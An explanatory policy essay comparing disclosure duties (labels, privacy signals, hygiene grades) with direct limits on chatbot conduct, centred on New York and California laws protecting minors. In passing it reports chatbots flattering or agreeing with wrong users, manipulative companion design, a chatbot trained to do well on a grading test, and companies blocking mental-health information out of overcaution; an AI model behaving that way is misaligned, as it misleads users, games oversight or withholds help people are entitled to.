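In an invented example, 2% of a biscuit's buyers read the label, and a healthier recipe costs $8,000 to develop but no more to bake. The recipe pays for itself within a year, and the other 98% of buyers get a healthier biscuit without reading anything. Careful readers can therefore protect others more easily with food labels than with software licences, where better terms cost the seller money on every copy.

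A label can lead a company to improve its product only if it describes something the company can change. A notice that a chatbot is AI doesn't do this, because the chatbot will still be AI whatever the company improves. A company could reduce how often its chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, so publishing that figure could lead to improvement.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could examine the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high, and some of the latter had to disclose this conflict of interest.

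Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those who disclosed the conflict suggested about $24. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were less accurate than those of people who didn't know. Disclosure may have made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, an effect called moral licensing, though they may also have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, so the effect could be smaller for a doctor who will see the same patient again.

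An AI company could gain a similar licence from the law. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, opposed a draft law on chatbots and children in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It complained that a company could be sued over a chatbot's output even if the chatbot had identified itself as AI in every interaction, and it wanted a "disclosure defense". With that defence, a notice that hardly affects users would still protect the company, which would have less reason to fix the chatbot.

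### Asking once and enforcing the answer

A browser can send its user's privacy choices to websites automatically. With Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, it sends every website the user visits a signal not to sell or share their data. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to obey the signal. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state, partly over its failure to obey it.

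Users still have to find the signal. Chrome and Safari had no built-in setting for it in October 2025, when California passed a law requiring browsers to include an easy-to-find setting from 1 January 2027.

The European Commission proposed a similar reform in November 2025. Websites would have to let people refuse with one click, wait six months before asking again, and eventually follow the choice people set in their browser. News publishers and other media companies wouldn't have to follow the browser setting. The proposal is part of the same package as the change on AI training data, and it isn't law yet.

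The case for a single setting is strong because it removes the interruptions that wear down people's attention. Farronato and colleagues estimated that it would benefit users more than even the best-designed banner. But websites must be legally required to respect it. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, reached the major browsers around 2011, and most websites ignored it because no law required them to respond. When Microsoft decided to switch it on by default, advertisers objected that it no longer expressed the user's choice.

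That objection has some merit. A single answer is also crude, since a person might accept tracking by a local newspaper but not by a data broker. A few browser makers, some of which sell advertising, also gain the power to design the question. The competition cases over Apple's tracking prompt show how closely regulators may then have to supervise them.

The Californian signal wouldn't stop a chatbot company from training on its own users' chats, because it covers only the sale and sharing of data. Users could refuse AI training through a second signal, but lawmakers would have to require companies to obey it.

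ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) proposes something similar for age. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, wants parents to be able to mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Websites and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark. Chatbots then wouldn't need to collect identity documents, but the system would miss a child who borrows an unmarked phone or whose parents never set the mark.

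### Information tied to a decision

People see a hygiene grade as they decide where to eat, and they can act on it by choosing another restaurant. San Francisco and the review site Yelp tried to make this information even easier to use. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores by 12% compared with other restaurants. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, so the alert seems to have influenced owners as well as customers.

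Explaining a number may help too. A review by Sinclair and colleagues, summarised in *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, found that menus with calorie counts alone had no significant effect (an estimated 31 fewer calories chosen). Menus that added context or interpretation led people to choose 67 fewer calories. The confidence interval for that second estimate runs from 18 to 117, which includes 31, so it's uncertain whether the explanation made the difference.

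Even a specific warning can fail to change behaviour. *Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing* (Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues) found no evidence that health warnings reduced the amount of alcohol people bought online. Most drinkers probably already knew about the risk, just as most chatbot users know they are talking to a machine.

AI notices would therefore work best if they gave people a fact they lack when they need it. A chatbot that recommends a vacuum cleaner could state that a company paid for the recommendation. ITIF supports requiring such a disclosure, similar to the US rules on paid search results. A news photograph could carry its agency and date, which would help a reader more than the absence of an AI label does. When a chatbot cites a court case, it could also warn users to check the case.

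Grades are harder to get right, because someone has to award them consistently. Ho and colleagues cite Ho's earlier conclusion that New York's restaurant inspectors varied too much for the city's grades to be reliable. A chatbot would be harder to grade than a kitchen, because its behaviour can change with every update and a company could train it to do well on the test. People may rely on a grade even when it is unreliable, so lawmakers should probably start with facts a regulator can check, such as whether an answer is paid for.

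### Testing notices and publishing the results

Lawmakers usually specify what a notice must contain. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the legal scholar Lauren Willis proposed that they instead specify what customers must understand. A company whose customers misunderstood its product would then have to improve the notice or simplify the product.

Parts of this idea are already law. Since 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has required financial firms to test important messages to customers where appropriate. California requires companies that handle the data of at least 10 million residents a year to publish how many requests they receive to stop selling it.

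Testing comprehension is cheap for a company with millions of users. With a random sample of 400 people, the margin of error is about five percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049

The test needs a comparison group that doesn't see the notice, because many people may already know what it tells them.

AI companies could publish other figures at little cost. A company that trains on users' chats could report how many people saw the consent prompt and how many refused. A platform could report what share of the AI-made content in a random sample had a label, a figure the public now gets only from outside researchers' small samples.

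Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, wants chatbot companies to report how often they detect a user in crisis, how often they are wrong, and how long it takes to connect the person with human help. California moved in this direction in September 2026 by requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The assessments and audits will cover the product's risks but may not show whether users understand its notices.

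Companies could manipulate any figure they calculate themselves, for example by asking an easy question or testing the notice on people who have just read it carefully. The figures can also be ambiguous, since a refusal rate of 2% might mean that users are happy to share their chats or that they can't find the switch. A regulator could reduce these problems by writing the questions itself and requiring companies to test a version with equally prominent buttons for accepting and refusing. If refusals then rose from 2% to 40%, the original design must have been suppressing them.

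### Regulating what chatbots do

Lawmakers can also regulate a chatbot's behaviour directly. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, bans twelve kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has human emotions, claim a personal relationship, flatter the user, or encourage secrecy or self-harm. It also may not use health or other personal information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

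California's new rules focus more on how companies manage risk. Besides the assessments and audits, they require age checks, limits on advertising and data use, and default settings that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. LaCasse writes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that California also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour.

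Nobody can yet measure whether these laws work. The argument for them is that a child doesn't have to notice, understand or believe anything to benefit. Warnings about flattery didn't reliably change how adults judged their own behaviour, whereas a chatbot that doesn't flatter avoids the problem without a warning. Oduro found that people who sought emotional support from chatbots knew they weren't talking to a human, and therefore recommends limits on manipulative design for adults too.

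The main difficulty is defining the banned behaviour. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). An earlier draft banned flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The final text has no such limit, so an AI maths tutor might break the law by saying "Well done, that was a clever answer". The twelve-hour rule could also stop the tutor from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia.

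Unclear rules can also suppress useful speech. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that New York's ban would discourage companies from offering adaptive tutoring and creative writing tools, and might push teenagers towards unregulated foreign services. ITIF fears that vague duties to prevent harm would make companies block information about mental health or sexuality. These groups represent or are funded by companies with an interest in the outcome, but a company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation does have good reason to be overcautious. US courts haven't settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.

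Age checks burden adults as well. In New York, a company may offer the banned features only to people whose age it has checked. It can't accept a user's word that they are an adult, but it must offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. It must delete the data afterwards, with narrow exceptions.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors, and an automated age check classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would restrict 90 minors and miss 10, but it would also restrict 90 adults, who would then have to prove their age some other way. OpenAI asks adults whom its system mistakes for minors to take a selfie, according to ITIF. A company could avoid age checks by removing the features it restricts for minors from everyone's chatbot. Removing encouragement of self-harm would be easy to accept, but many adults would want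 to keep a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

### Why companies may prefer disclosure duties

Companies have good reasons to prefer disclosure duties to limits on conduct. A notice costs little, leaves the product as it is, and may help a company defend itself in court. US judges also tend to be more willing to accept rules that make companies state plain facts than rules that restrict what they say.

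Their lobbying mostly fits this. CCIA and The Business Council both argued that New York should give its 2025 companion law, which relies on notices and crisis protocols, time to work before banning any features. *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (LexisNexis, 2025), published before the final votes, reported that technology groups favoured California's SB 243, the law with the three-hour reminders, over a broader bill on chatbots that encourage harmful behaviour in minors. The governor later vetoed the broader bill. *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Consumer Technology Association has also opposed a New York bill to stop chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals.

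Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar chatbot bills in six states. Google publicly supported at least three of the bills. They typically required regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but most exempted chatbots built into another service. They also limited users' ability to sue. One campaigner feared that legislators would think they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected.

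This evidence doesn't prove that companies always choose disclosure. The bills Google supported typically also required safeguards on suicide and banned sexual content for minors. SB 243 let injured users sue, yet technology groups preferred it to the alternative. Companies also try to weaken disclosure duties, as they did with SB 243's reminders for adults. They seem to favour whichever proposal would cost them least, which is often the one that requires a notice.

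Some of their objections also improved the law. The Business Council pointed out that an early New York draft would have stopped chatbots from using the word "I", even to say that they had found three products. The final version has no such ban and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

New York's notice law did not prevent a stronger one either. The reminders took effect in November 2025, and the ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors followed within a year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the ban passed the state Assembly unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups. Moving from a label to a ban took longer for trans fat. US regulators required the label from 2006 and decided in 2015 to remove the main artificial source from food, after many companies had already changed their recipes.
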